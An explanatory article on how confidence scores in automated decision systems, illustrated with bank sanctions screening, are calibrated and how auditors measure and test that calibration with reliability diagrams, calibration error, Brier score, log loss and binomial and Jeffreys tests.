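# Calibration of confidence scores in automated decision systems and how auditors verify them

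## Confidence scores, decisions and what calibration means

An automated decision system takes in the facts of a case, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a payment, and returns a decision. Many of these systems attach a number to the decision, usually between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100, and organisations often use it to decide whether a person reviews the case. Stated confidence is the probability a system gives that its decision on a case is correct. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of decisions at that confidence that prove correct. An organisation that closes cases based on the number needs the two to agree.

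Sanctions screening is a typical use. Governments publish lists of people and companies that banks may not deal with, and banks check their customers and payments against those lists. Huyut (2026) points out in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* that almost all the resulting alerts are false, because many listed people have common names, several aliases and surnames that are spelled differently in different languages.

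Suppose a bank's screening system flags a payment because the payee's first name, Abdurrahman, matches that of a man on a sanctions list and their surnames are similar. A model gives 0.99 confidence that the match is false and the payment can go ahead. Letting a flagged customer, payment or shipment proceed is called a clearance. A wrong clearance here would send money to a sanctioned person.

### From the flagged payment to a decision

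The 0.99 comes near the end of a chain. A name search starts it by comparing the payee with every entry on the list; in Huyut's set-up, a similarity of 85 or more out of 100 raised an alert. The model then works from the features of the case, meaning the recorded facts that might bear on the answer: how close the names are, whether the dates of birth agree, the two nationalities. It combines them into a raw score, which statisticians call a logit and which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula, the sigmoid, squeezes the raw score z into the range from 0 to 1:

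p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function converts a raw score of 0 to 0.5, 2.2 to 0.90, and 4.6 to 0.99. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the usual way to turn a network's output into a probability. The formula guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but it does not compare that number with the outcomes of earlier cases.

Last comes the auto-clear threshold, the stated confidence above which the bank clears a case without human review. If the bank has set it at 0.98, the payment goes through and nobody sees it. If the threshold is 0.995, the payment waits for a level-1 analyst, who compares names and dates by hand and passes whatever remains doubtful to a level-2 investigator. (Where the threshold belongs depends on what each kind of error costs.)

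Huyut tested language models on the level-1 analyst's work, using real sanctions lists and synthetic customers. Three models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers to level 2 for every 1,000 screened, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that cleared only people whose dates of birth conflicted with the list. The models also cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed persons who had raised an alert. They returned a decision and a reason but no probability, so a bank had no score for picking out the doubtful clearances. A bank could not safely rely on the reasons instead, because one model often described the name and date correctly and then cleared the person anyway.

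Some errors happen before any model runs. Huyut's name search found only 69% of listed persons whose Arabic-origin names appeared in Turkish spelling. The rest raised no alert and received no score, so checking alert scores cannot reveal that they were missed.

### Four numbers that people call confidence

The 0.99 in the payment case is a class probability, meaning the probability of one of the possible answers, here "false match". It implies a frequency, which an auditor can test, but the auditor also needs to know which outcome it refers to. *How the Search Algorithm Works*, from the screening vendor ComplyAdvantage, defines the match score as the "predicted probability that a compliance analyst would escalate" a profile, so the score predicts an analyst's decision. If analysts habitually clear one kind of true match, the score can predict their decisions perfectly and still be wrong about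 which profiles are true matches.

A risk score ranks cases by urgency, and its values need not mean anything beyond that order. The vendor FullCircl publishes a table of scores from 0.1 upwards in which an inexact name match scores 0.2, the same match with an agreeing year of birth 0.4, and an exact name match 0.6. A score of 0.6 does not imply a 60% chance of anything. The order should also be checked, because the table gives an exact name match with a conflicting country 0.7, more than an exact name match alone, although the vendor's own rules rank a country mismatch lowest.

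A name-similarity score measures how alike two strings of letters are. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs a public search tool with a slider that sets a "confidence rating", but the underlying score compares sounds and characters, and OFAC explains that 100 means the names are identical. Only the name field uses this fuzzy matching, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), so two unrelated men who share a name score 100. Anyone who mistook this score for the model's output in the payment case would draw the opposite conclusion, since a similarity of 0.99 is a reason to stop the payment. The word "calibrated" can also mislead. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes one of its matching methods as calibrated for a default threshold of 0.7, which means that the developers tuned it to work with that cut-off, not that 70% of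 the matches scoring 0.7 are real.

Finally, a language model can write a percentage in its answer when a prompt asks for one, producing it as text in the same way as the rest of the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares this with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" and with a method that asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probability it assigns to the word "true". That probability is again a class probability, but the method requires access to word probabilities, which commercial suppliers often withhold. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, therefore tested only written percentages, on 200 four-choice questions. Five of fifteen models had a larger mean squared difference between probability and outcome than a guesser who picks at random and always writes 25%. A written percentage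 may be well calibrated, but a bank has to establish that by testing.

### The definition

Calibration in its exact form is a condition on every value c that the stated confidence can take:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

A system is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives confidence c, the share of correct decisions is c. Of 1,000 cases at 0.90, about 900 should be right, though chance alone will often move the count by ten or twenty. Of 1,000 payments cleared at 0.99, about ten should turn out to be true matches that the system wrongly cleared. A bank may find that hard to accept even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

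The calibration condition applies to groups of cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten cases scored at 0.7, seven of which are right. The group is perfectly calibrated, but each case is either right or wrong, so its score is off by either 0.3 or 0.7. Likewise, the payee either is the listed man or isn't, so the 0.99 can be accurate only for the group of payments that share that score.

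Whether a confidence score is calibrated also depends on the mix of cases. In Huyut's test one model, Gemma, cleared 1,646 innocent customers and 17 listed persons, so about 99% of its clearances were right and a confidence score of 0.99 would have been accurate for them. But listed persons made up a far larger share of the test population than they do of a bank's customers. If only one alert in 1,000 were a true match, a model with the same error rates would make about one wrong clearance in every 65,000, and 0.99 would be much too low.

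Pooling clearances and escalations can also hide an error. Suppose a system makes 500 of each, all at 0.90 confidence. If 420 of the clearances and 480 of the escalations are right, the total is 900 out of 1,000 and the system passes. Yet 16% of the clearances, which nobody reviews, are wrong. Lane distinguishes calibration of the chosen answer, which lets such errors cancel out, from the stricter class-wise calibration, which tests the probabilities of each possible answer separately.

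### Accuracy, ranking ability and calibration

A model can be accurate but badly calibrated. For example, System A might review ten alerts, nine of them false matches and one a true match. It assigns a 0.6 probability of a false match to each of the nine and 0.4 to the true match, and it clears every alert that scores above 0.5. All ten decisions are right, but the system's stated confidence in each is only 0.6.

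System B gives all ten alerts a score of 0.9 and clears them all. Nine decisions are right, so System B is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it clears the listed person along with everyone else. Its score is just the base rate, the overall share of false matches. At the bank where one alert in 1,000 is true, the same method would give every alert 0.999, which looks impressive but is equally uninformative. A calibrated score of 0.99 at that bank would mean that a payment is ten times more likely than the average alert to be a true match.

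System B lacks ranking ability, which is how well a score puts cases of one kind above cases of the other, whatever its numerical values. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) treats ranking ability separately from calibration because the usual ranking test gives the same result after any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. For example, a supplier could halve every score without changing the result. This also makes System A easy to repair, since mapping 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 would fix its calibration on these ten cases without changing their order. Rescaling cannot give System B ranking ability, because equal scores stay equal.

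### The reliability diagram

The reliability diagram, the standard picture of calibration, plots observed correctness against stated confidence. To draw one, an auditor sorts past decisions into bins by stated confidence, say from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1, and calculates the share of correct decisions in each. If a bin holds 200 decisions with a mean confidence of 0.86 and 150 of them were right, its point goes at 0.86 across and 0.75 up. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal, as in this example, means the system is overconfident in that range, and a point above it means the system is underconfident. Lane recommends placing the point at the bin's mean confidence because the middle of the bin is misleading when most scores are near one end.

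The choice of bins can change a reliability diagram considerably. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Their method sets the bins from the data, under the single rule that observed correctness may never fall as stated confidence rises. This removes the auditor's discretion over the bins, but the sample is still small, and they add bands to show how far chance alone could move the curve.

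The basic diagram also leaves out how many cases each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, so it needs a histogram beside it. Its scale is too coarse for checking automatic clearance. With ten equal-width bins, a payment scored 0.99 shares a bin with one scored 0.91. If decisions at 0.99 are right 97% of the time, the point is only 0.02 below the diagonal, but the bank makes three times as many wrong clearances as it expects. An auditor of the payment system would need a separate, enlarged plot of the range above the threshold.

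### Who checks the scores, and what they need

Several parties may check the bank's model, and their roles differ. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026, is a useful guide to the roles inside a bank, although it doesn't cover generative AI. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different auditors usually have.

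| Who checks | Main task | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's testers | Try the model on cases it was not built from, including later ones | Full |
| Independent validation team | Judge the design and compare outputs with real outcomes | Full for the bank's own model; perhaps no code or data for a vendor's |
| Internal audit | Judge whether testing and validation are rigorous, generally without repeating them | The bank's own records |
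| Outside auditor | Test the system and review its documents under agreed conditions | Partial |
| Supervisor | Check that the organisation meets its legal duties | Partial or full |

DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, a paper from a forum of four UK regulators, describes outside auditors as including researchers and others who examine a system on their own initiative, usually by trying inputs and watching the outputs. State audit offices audit government systems, and the UK's office has published a method for this jointly with four others.

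An auditor needs four records for each case: the score, the decision, the outcome label and the model version. The score needs to be the one the system used when it decided, with its decimals, because 0.986 and 0.994 both round to 0.99. The decision record needs to note any analyst who overrode it. The outcome label records whether the decision was later found to be correct, either through events or by expert review. This label is hard to get because nobody looks at a payment that clears automatically, so Huyut argues that banks should draw their review samples from clearances. The auditor needs the model version because if a supplier replaces an overconfident model with an underconfident one halfway through the year, the pooled figures may look fine even though neither model was well calibrated.

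Different people often hold these records. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* notes that a model's developers almost never own it within the decision process.

### Opaque internal variables

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, arranged in layers, between the features and the raw score. Some models have a few hundred of these numbers, and large ones have vastly more. Training determines how the network computes them, and no one assigns them a meaning. An analyst can look up and dispute a feature such as "Date of birth conflicts with the list", but a value of 3.7 in the network's second layer is an opaque internal variable, a learned quantity that has no agreed meaning and that the auditor may not be able to see.

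Some units have no single meaning that a label could capture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research that tries to explain networks by their inner workings, describes units that respond strongly to two distinct concepts and influence the model's behaviour on both. A unit in the payment model might respond to Turkish spellings and also to an unrelated pattern in the dates. If an auditor named it "the spelling unit", the name would cover only part of what it responds to.

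Whether the auditor can see such a unit depends on the access the supplier grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and observe outputs, from white-box access to the inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and code. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses finer levels, in which the auditor gets the output alone, then the raw score, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

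*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that language models form a representation of confidence just after answering, store it, and retrieve it when a prompt asks for a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but the written confidence followed an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The two findings are compatible, since a stored quantity can drive the written number without tracking correctness very well. An auditor can measure the calibration of that number using only scores and outcome labels. The internal variables matter when the auditor wants to know why the number is miscalibrated, or whether its calibration will hold for payments unlike those already checked.

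## Measuring the gap between stated confidence and correctness

A reliability diagram shows an auditor where stated confidence and correctness diverge. The auditor usually also needs a number to compare two suppliers or write a limit into a contract. Lane counts 82 measures of calibration and reports that researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since 2017. Most audits can manage with a few: expected and maximum calibration error, the Brier score, log loss, and the calibration intercept and slope. These can give conflicting results for the same system because each weights the same mistakes differently.

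### An example with 10,000 alerts

Suppose the bank in the payment case obtains outcome labels for 10,000 alerts that its model judged to be false matches. The model gave them only three confidence values. (These are made-up figures, with far more true matches than a real bank would see.)

| Stated confidence | Alerts | Share right | Wrong decisions the confidence implies | Wrong decisions found |
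|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 97% | 50 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 91% | 300 | 270 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | 60% | 600 | 800 |

The auto-clear threshold is 0.98, so the 5,000 alerts at 0.99 went through without review and analysts looked at the rest.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed correctness over groups of similar scores, weighted by group size:

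ECE = Σ wₖ |oₖ − cₖ|

Here wₖ is group k's share of all cases, oₖ is the share of its decisions that were right, and cₖ is its mean stated confidence. The three gaps are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.020 = 0.033

Stated confidence is off by 3.3 percentage points on average. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, which here is 10 percentage points.

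*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says that scientific papers usually report ECE, but suggests that the maximum error may matter more when users are risk-averse. However, the maximum error depends on a single bin, which may contain very few cases. If the bank added one incorrect alert with a confidence of 0.55, and that alert were alone in its bin, the maximum error would rise from 0.10 to 0.55 while ECE would barely change.

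### Large gaps and costly gaps

The 0.99 group contains 150 wrong clearances, three times as many as its stated confidence implies. Yet it adds only 0.010 to ECE, half as much as the 0.70 group, whose errors an analyst has a chance to catch. ECE weights each group's gap by its share of cases and doesn't account for how much harm its errors do.

The threshold gives some idea of how many wrong decisions its users accept for each right one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that surgeons who choose advanced surgery whenever the risk of ovarian cancer reaches 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. By the same reasoning, a bank that clears alerts above 0.98 accepts one wrong clearance for every 49 right ones. The 0.99 group had about one wrong clearance for every 32 right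 ones. Had the model stated the true figure of 0.97, all 5,000 alerts would have gone to an analyst. Correcting 0.70 to 0.60, a gap five times as large, would have changed no decision because both scores are below the threshold.

ECE is especially misleading for rare events because, as Lane points out, it stays small whenever the probabilities themselves are small. If a model puts the probability of a true match at 0.001 and the actual rate is 0.01, the model is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009.

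### The Brier score, log loss and honest probabilities

ECE needs groups. The Brier score and log loss instead compare each stated probability pᵢ with its own outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower values are better for both the Brier score and log loss. A decision made at 0.99 confidence adds 0.0001 to the Brier sum if it is right and 0.9801 if it is wrong. The average Brier score over the 10,000 alerts is 0.0894. A wrong decision adds 4.61 to the log loss sum at 0.99 confidence, 2.30 at 0.90 and 1.20 at 0.70. The average log loss over the alerts is 0.304.

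Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Van Calster and colleagues put it this way in their 2024 overview: a proper measure "cannot be fooled". The algebra is short. Suppose 97% of the decisions in a group are right and the supplier may state any probability p for them. The group's expected Brier score is

0.97(1 − p)² + 0.03p² = (p − 0.97)² + 0.0291

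The squared term is zero only at p = 0.97, so every other stated confidence scores worse. Stating 0.99 gives an expected score of 0.0295, and stating 1 gives 0.0300. The expected log loss is −0.97 ln p − 0.03 ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero also gives p = 0.97.

Some natural-looking measures, such as mean absolute error, fail this test. Mean absolute error averages the absolute difference between probability and outcome, and its expected value for the same group is 0.97 − 0.94p. This falls as p rises, so a supplier paid by this measure would do best to claim certainty every time.

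A supplier could not improve ECE by claiming certainty, but could game it by replacing all three scores with 0.878, the share of the 10,000 decisions that were right. ECE would fall from 0.033 to zero, although the model would become as uninformative as System B in the earlier example. The Brier score would rise from 0.0894 to 0.1071, so an auditor could detect the change. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for a proper score alongside any ECE figure.

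Log loss is infinite if a model states a probability of exactly 1 and the decision is wrong. A single case can also have a large effect at probabilities just below 1. One alert cleared at 0.999999 and later labelled wrong would add 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 alerts. Lane warns that this becomes a serious problem when some outcome labels are mistaken, as a few usually are when the labels come from expert review. The Brier score limits the effect because no single case can score more than 1.

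### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score of 0.0894 is hard to interpret alone, because it mixes calibration with ranking ability and with the difficulty of the cases. When several cases share each score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(cₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

where ō is the overall share of right decisions, 0.878. For the 10,000 alerts this gives 0.0022 − 0.0200 + 0.1071, which comes to 0.0894 before rounding.

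Reliability, 0.0022, is the squared version of the calibration gap, so lower is better. Recalibration could lower the score by at most this amount, by giving each group its observed frequency. Resolution, 0.0200, measures how much correctness differs between groups, and it reduces the score because separating good decisions from bad ones is useful. It captures only differences between confidence scores, so it misses grouping loss, the error left when cases with different true probabilities receive the same confidence score. Uncertainty, 0.1071, is the score a model would get by assigning a confidence of 0.878 to every case, and it depends only on the cases.

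Brier scores from two banks are rarely comparable because of the uncertainty term. At a bank where one alert in 1,000 is a true match, uncertainty is about 0.001. A Brier score of 0.001 there is no better than the bank would get by assigning every alert the base rate, even though it is far lower than 0.0894.

Lane cautions that most models produce scores with many decimals, so hardly any two cases share one. If every score is unique, the resolution and uncertainty terms cancel out and "reliability" equals the whole Brier score, so the auditor learns nothing new from splitting it. To avoid this, the auditor has to group or smooth the scores first, and how they do so affects the result just as it affects ECE.

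Miscalibration also adds to the log loss of the 10,000 alerts, which would fall from 0.304 to 0.293 if the bank replaced the three scores with the observed rates of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.60. Comparing each group's share of this excess with its share of the other measures shows how differently the measures weight the same errors.

| Stated confidence | Share of ECE | Share of Brier reliability | Share of excess log loss |
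|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30% | 9% | 58% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 61% | 90% | 40% |

The Brier reliability term squares each gap, so the 0.70 group's large gap dominates it. Log loss depends more on ratios, and at 0.99 the model's errors were three times as frequent as its confidence implied. For a bank mainly concerned with cases above the auto-clear threshold, log loss is the most informative of the three measures, provided the bank trusts its labels.

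### Calibration intercept and slope

ECE and the Brier score do not show whether a model is too confident or too cautious, which can matter a good deal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of heart-disease risk that a study had tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, but one overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, that model selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model selected 110.

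Medical statisticians describe such errors with a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's own scores, as in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and q is the probability that the regression fits to the outcomes. The intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1. A negative intercept means that stated probabilities are too high overall, and a positive one means they are too low. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease, developed at 18 European and American centres, that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when doctors in Innsbruck tested it. Its risk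 estimates were too high overall and too extreme, and refitting the model on the local patients improved them.

For the 10,000 alerts, the regression gives a slope of 0.89 and an intercept of −0.14. If an analyst fixes the slope at 1 so that the intercept measures only overall overconfidence, the intercept is −0.33. Published intercepts use both conventions, so an auditor should ask which one a supplier followed.

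An intercept and a slope can describe only a simple curve. The fitted line in this example implies about 95 wrong clearances in the 0.99 group, when there were 150, because it is fitted to all the groups together. Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a calibration curve close to the diagonal. The slope alone guarantees even less, because if a supplier added 2 to every raw score, all the probabilities would rise, some of them steeply, and the slope would not change. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers using the slope nevertheless explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

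### How the choice of bins changes ECE

The example was easy because the model used only three scores. With continuous scores, ECE depends on the choice of bins, just as the reliability diagram does. Suppose the auditor uses ten bins of equal width and puts a score of exactly 0.90 in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. Each of the three groups then has its own bin, and ECE is 0.033. If the supplier issues an update that raises the 0.90 scores to 0.9001, those 3,000 alerts move into the top bin with the 0.99 group. Mean confidence in that bin is 0.956 and observed correctness is 0.948. ECE drops to 0.027, although no decision changed and no score moved by more than 0.0001.

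It drops because the model was slightly underconfident at 0.90 and overconfident at 0.99, and the two errors partly cancel within the bin, as they can when an auditor pools clearances with escalations. The errors can also cancel completely. If half of a bin's alerts score 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half score 0.99 and are right 91% of the time, the bin shows no gap. This is the worst arrangement for automatic clearance because the riskier alerts have the higher scores.

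Lane describes a signed version of ECE that can reveal some of this. It drops the absolute value, so overconfidence counts as negative and underconfidence as positive. For the original three groups, the signed value is −0.027, smaller in magnitude than the ECE of 0.033, so the model is overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. Neither version detects errors that cancel out within a bin.

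### Why a well-calibrated model can look miscalibrated

Narrower bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer cases in each, so chance creates apparent gaps even when confidence is well calibrated. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the mechanism folding. If a group is perfectly calibrated, its observed correctness will sometimes fall above the stated confidence and sometimes below, and over many samples these errors average to zero. ECE takes absolute values before averaging, which folds the negative errors onto the positive side, so the average is about 0.8 standard errors (exactly √(2/π) if the errors follow a normal distribution) instead of zero.

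This effect is large in the three-score example. A perfectly calibrated model that used the same scores in the same proportions would have an average ECE of 0.0035 on 10,000 alerts and 0.035 on 100 alerts. The average on 100 alerts is higher than the miscalibrated model's ECE on the full set.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues demonstrated the bias on records of 40,830 heart-attack patients. They fitted a model of 30-day mortality to 8,830 of them, froze it, and measured its calibration on samples of different sizes drawn from the other 32,000. They used the integrated calibration index, which is closely related to ECE but uses a smooth curve instead of bins. The index averaged 13.0 per thousand in samples of 500 and 4.4 per thousand on all 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 in the samples of 500, so nearly all of the apparent error there was noise.

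The same bias distorts comparisons between groups of customers. If a bank computes ECE separately for each nationality, the smallest groups will tend to have the highest ECE even when the model is equally well calibrated for every group. Real differences may exist too, since models are often trained on fewer examples from small groups, but an auditor cannot separate the two causes using the raw ECE values alone.

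Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore propose corrections, the most effective of which estimates how large the true errors would have to be to produce the observed average after folding. It cut the figure for samples of 500 from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand, much closer to the 3.9 it gave on the full 32,000. The method sometimes overcorrected when a model was miscalibrated, so it suits cases where either the measured error or the sample is small.

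### How Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias

On real data nobody knows the true calibration error, which makes the bias of an estimate hard to measure. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, got around this by simulation. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted two smooth curves to each, one for how often every confidence value occurs and one for how often decisions at that confidence are right. Treating the curves as the truth, they could calculate the calibration error exactly. They then drew 1,000 artificial samples, computed the usual estimate on each, and subtracted the true value from the average. (They used a squared form of ECE, which reacts more strongly to large gaps.)

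The standard method, which uses 15 bins of equal width, was badly biased. It overestimated the gap most for perfectly calibrated models, but it could also underestimate the gap for others. With unlimited data, sampling noise disappears, but overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin still cancel out, so any binned estimate is too low or at best exact. For each sample size, some number of bins balances the upward error from noise against the downward error from cancellation, and that number grows with the sample.

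Roelofs and colleagues proposed a method called ECE-sweep for choosing the number of bins. The auditor starts with two bins holding equal numbers of cases, then tries three, four and so on, and stops when a bin with higher confidence shows lower correctness than the bin before it. The auditor then uses the last number of bins tried before this happened. The method assumes that correctness rises with confidence, so any dip must be noise. An auditor who suspects that a model is less reliable at its highest scores should not make that assumption, because a real dip would also stop the sweep and leave the bins wider.

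In the simulations, the average size of the bias was about a third smaller for ECE-sweep than for an older "debiased" estimate, which subtracts the noise each bin is likely to contribute. The debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated models. The choice between them therefore depends on how well calibrated the auditor expects the model to be, which is what the audit is meant to measure.

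The bias also affected the choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, the researchers tested which of three methods an analyst would choose by minimising measured error. The analyst would choose the best method for three classifiers using standard ECE and for seven using ECE-sweep. Ten classifiers is a small sample, and the best method was itself identified from fitted curves, but the result suggests that a poor estimate of calibration error can lead a supplier to choose the wrong method.

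### Equal-mass bins, kernels and smooth versions

The easiest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which hold the same number of cases each. Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased than equal-width bins for every binned estimate they tried. Classifiers often give most cases a very high score, so with equal-width bins most cases fall in the top bin and other bins are nearly empty. Equal-mass bins divide that high-scoring range finely, which is also where an auto-clear threshold usually lies. The drawback is that bins are wider elsewhere, and a single bin may have to span 0.5 to 0.8 to include enough cases.

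Kernel methods estimate correctness without bins. For a score of 0.97, they average the outcomes of all cases, giving less weight to cases with scores further from 0.97. A tiny change in a score then changes the result only slightly. But the auditor has to choose a bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights shrink, and a wide one will blur a sudden drop in correctness near 0.99. A default bandwidth can also produce a large bias. One kernel estimate beat binning in its developers' tests on simple artificial data, but when Roelofs and colleagues tried it on realistic score distributions, it had a much larger bias than any of the binned methods.

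Smooth ECE, which Lane also reviews, removes the need to choose a bandwidth. It uses a short search to find the bandwidth that equals the calibration error it produces. This suits a contract or a regulation because neither side can adjust a setting to get a better figure. However, smooth ECE measures a smoothed quantity, so a limit written for ordinary ECE does not apply to it.

To compute a cumulative measure, an auditor sorts the cases by confidence, keeps a running total of outcome minus stated probability, and divides the total's largest distance from zero by the number of cases. This requires no bins or bandwidth. For the 10,000 alerts, the result is 0.027. Opposite errors in successive score ranges can still offset each other in the running total.

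### Measuring the error on held-out cases

All these estimates use the same cases to find the calibration curve and to measure its distance from the diagonal, so noise in the curve counts as calibration error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. It divides the labelled cases into five parts, uses four to fit a correction to the scores, and measures the correction's effect on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for measurement.

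For the absolute gap, only the direction of the correction matters. Suppose four parts of the data indicate that 0.99 is too high. The method then takes the alerts with that score in the fifth part and averages 0.99 minus the outcome. In the example, this comes to about 0.02. If the four parts had indicated by chance that 0.99 was too low, the same alerts would have contributed −0.02. Mistakes in the learned correction therefore lower the estimate, so on average it cannot exceed the true error.

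Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimates of calibration error on 176 yes/no classifiers. To know the true error, they fitted a separate model to the real outcomes and drew new labels from it. Most of the estimates that reuse the same cases were too high in 69% to 98% of the trials, while the held-out versions were too high in 13% to 34%. The default version of V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the squared error.

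V-ECE's lower bias did not make it clearly more accurate. On the absolute gap, plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with default V-ECE, and estimates that reuse the same cases were better at ranking the eight models on each dataset. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the comparison provides less evidence about poorly calibrated models. An auditor comparing suppliers can reasonably keep to equal-mass bins. V-ECE is more useful when the auditor has to defend a finding of miscalibration, because a supplier cannot dismiss the figure as a product of upward bias. The supplier could still argue that the figure arose by chance, which a significance test would address.

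## Testing calibration and choosing a sample size

To run a significance test, an auditor assumes that the model is calibrated (the null hypothesis) and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one measured (the p-value). If the p-value is below a limit fixed beforehand, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

Several of the standard tests come from bank lending, where the score is a probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a year. Banks sort borrowers into rating grades, give each grade one PD, and later compare it with the share who defaulted. For a clearance, the equivalent of the PD is the stated error rate, which is 1 minus the stated confidence. Testing a grade with a PD of 1% in which 10 of 500 borrowers defaulted is therefore statistically the same as testing 500 payments cleared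 at 0.99, of which reviewers found 10 to be wrong, because the bank expected five in each case.

### The binomial test

The binomial test adds up the probabilities of the observed number of errors and of every larger number:

P(at least D errors) = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i), for i from D to N

Here N is the number of cases, p is the stated error rate, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. For 10 errors in 500 cases and a stated rate of 1%, the sum is 0.031, so the auditor rejects the stated rate at the 5% level. With nine errors, the sum would be 0.067, and the auditor would not reject it.

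There is a shortcut for large groups. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, reject a grade at the 5% level when its default rate reaches

p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For 500 cases at 1% this limit is 1.73%, so nine errors (1.8%) would fail even though they pass the exact test. The shortcut assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but counts of rare errors are lopsided, so an auditor with a small group should use the exact sum.

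Both versions assume that errors occur independently and that every case in the group has the same error rate. Under those assumptions, no other test at the same significance level detects more understated PDs, according to *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, a 2005 working paper from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. The test can still miss many understated rates. If the true error rate were 2%, twice the stated rate, a sample of 500 would contain ten or more errors only 54% of the time.

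### The Jeffreys test in the ECB's instructions

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) tell them to check their PDs each year with a Jeffreys test. For D defaults among N customers,

p-value = F(PD), where F is the distribution function of Beta(D + ½, N − D + ½)

A beta distribution spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1, and its distribution function gives the probability below a chosen value. The test is Bayesian, so it starts with a distribution for the unknown default rate and updates it with data. The starting distribution is Beta(½, ½), a conventional choice when there is no prior information. After D defaults among N customers, the updated distribution is the one in the formula. The p-value is therefore the probability, given the starting distribution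 and the data, that the true default rate is no higher than the bank's PD.

In the example, the updated distribution is Beta(10.5, 490.5), which has a mean of 10.5/501, or 2.1%. The probability that the true rate is 1% or less is about 2.05%.

*Proving prediction prudence* (Tasche, 2020) compares the Jeffreys test with the binomial test, whose p-value equals the distribution function of Beta(D, N − D + 1) at the same PD. The parameters differ by only half a default, so the two tests usually give similar results unless defaults are very few. They can still disagree when the p-values are near the limit. With nine defaults, the Jeffreys p-value is 0.046 and the binomial p-value is 0.067, so the grade fails the Jeffreys test but passes the binomial test.

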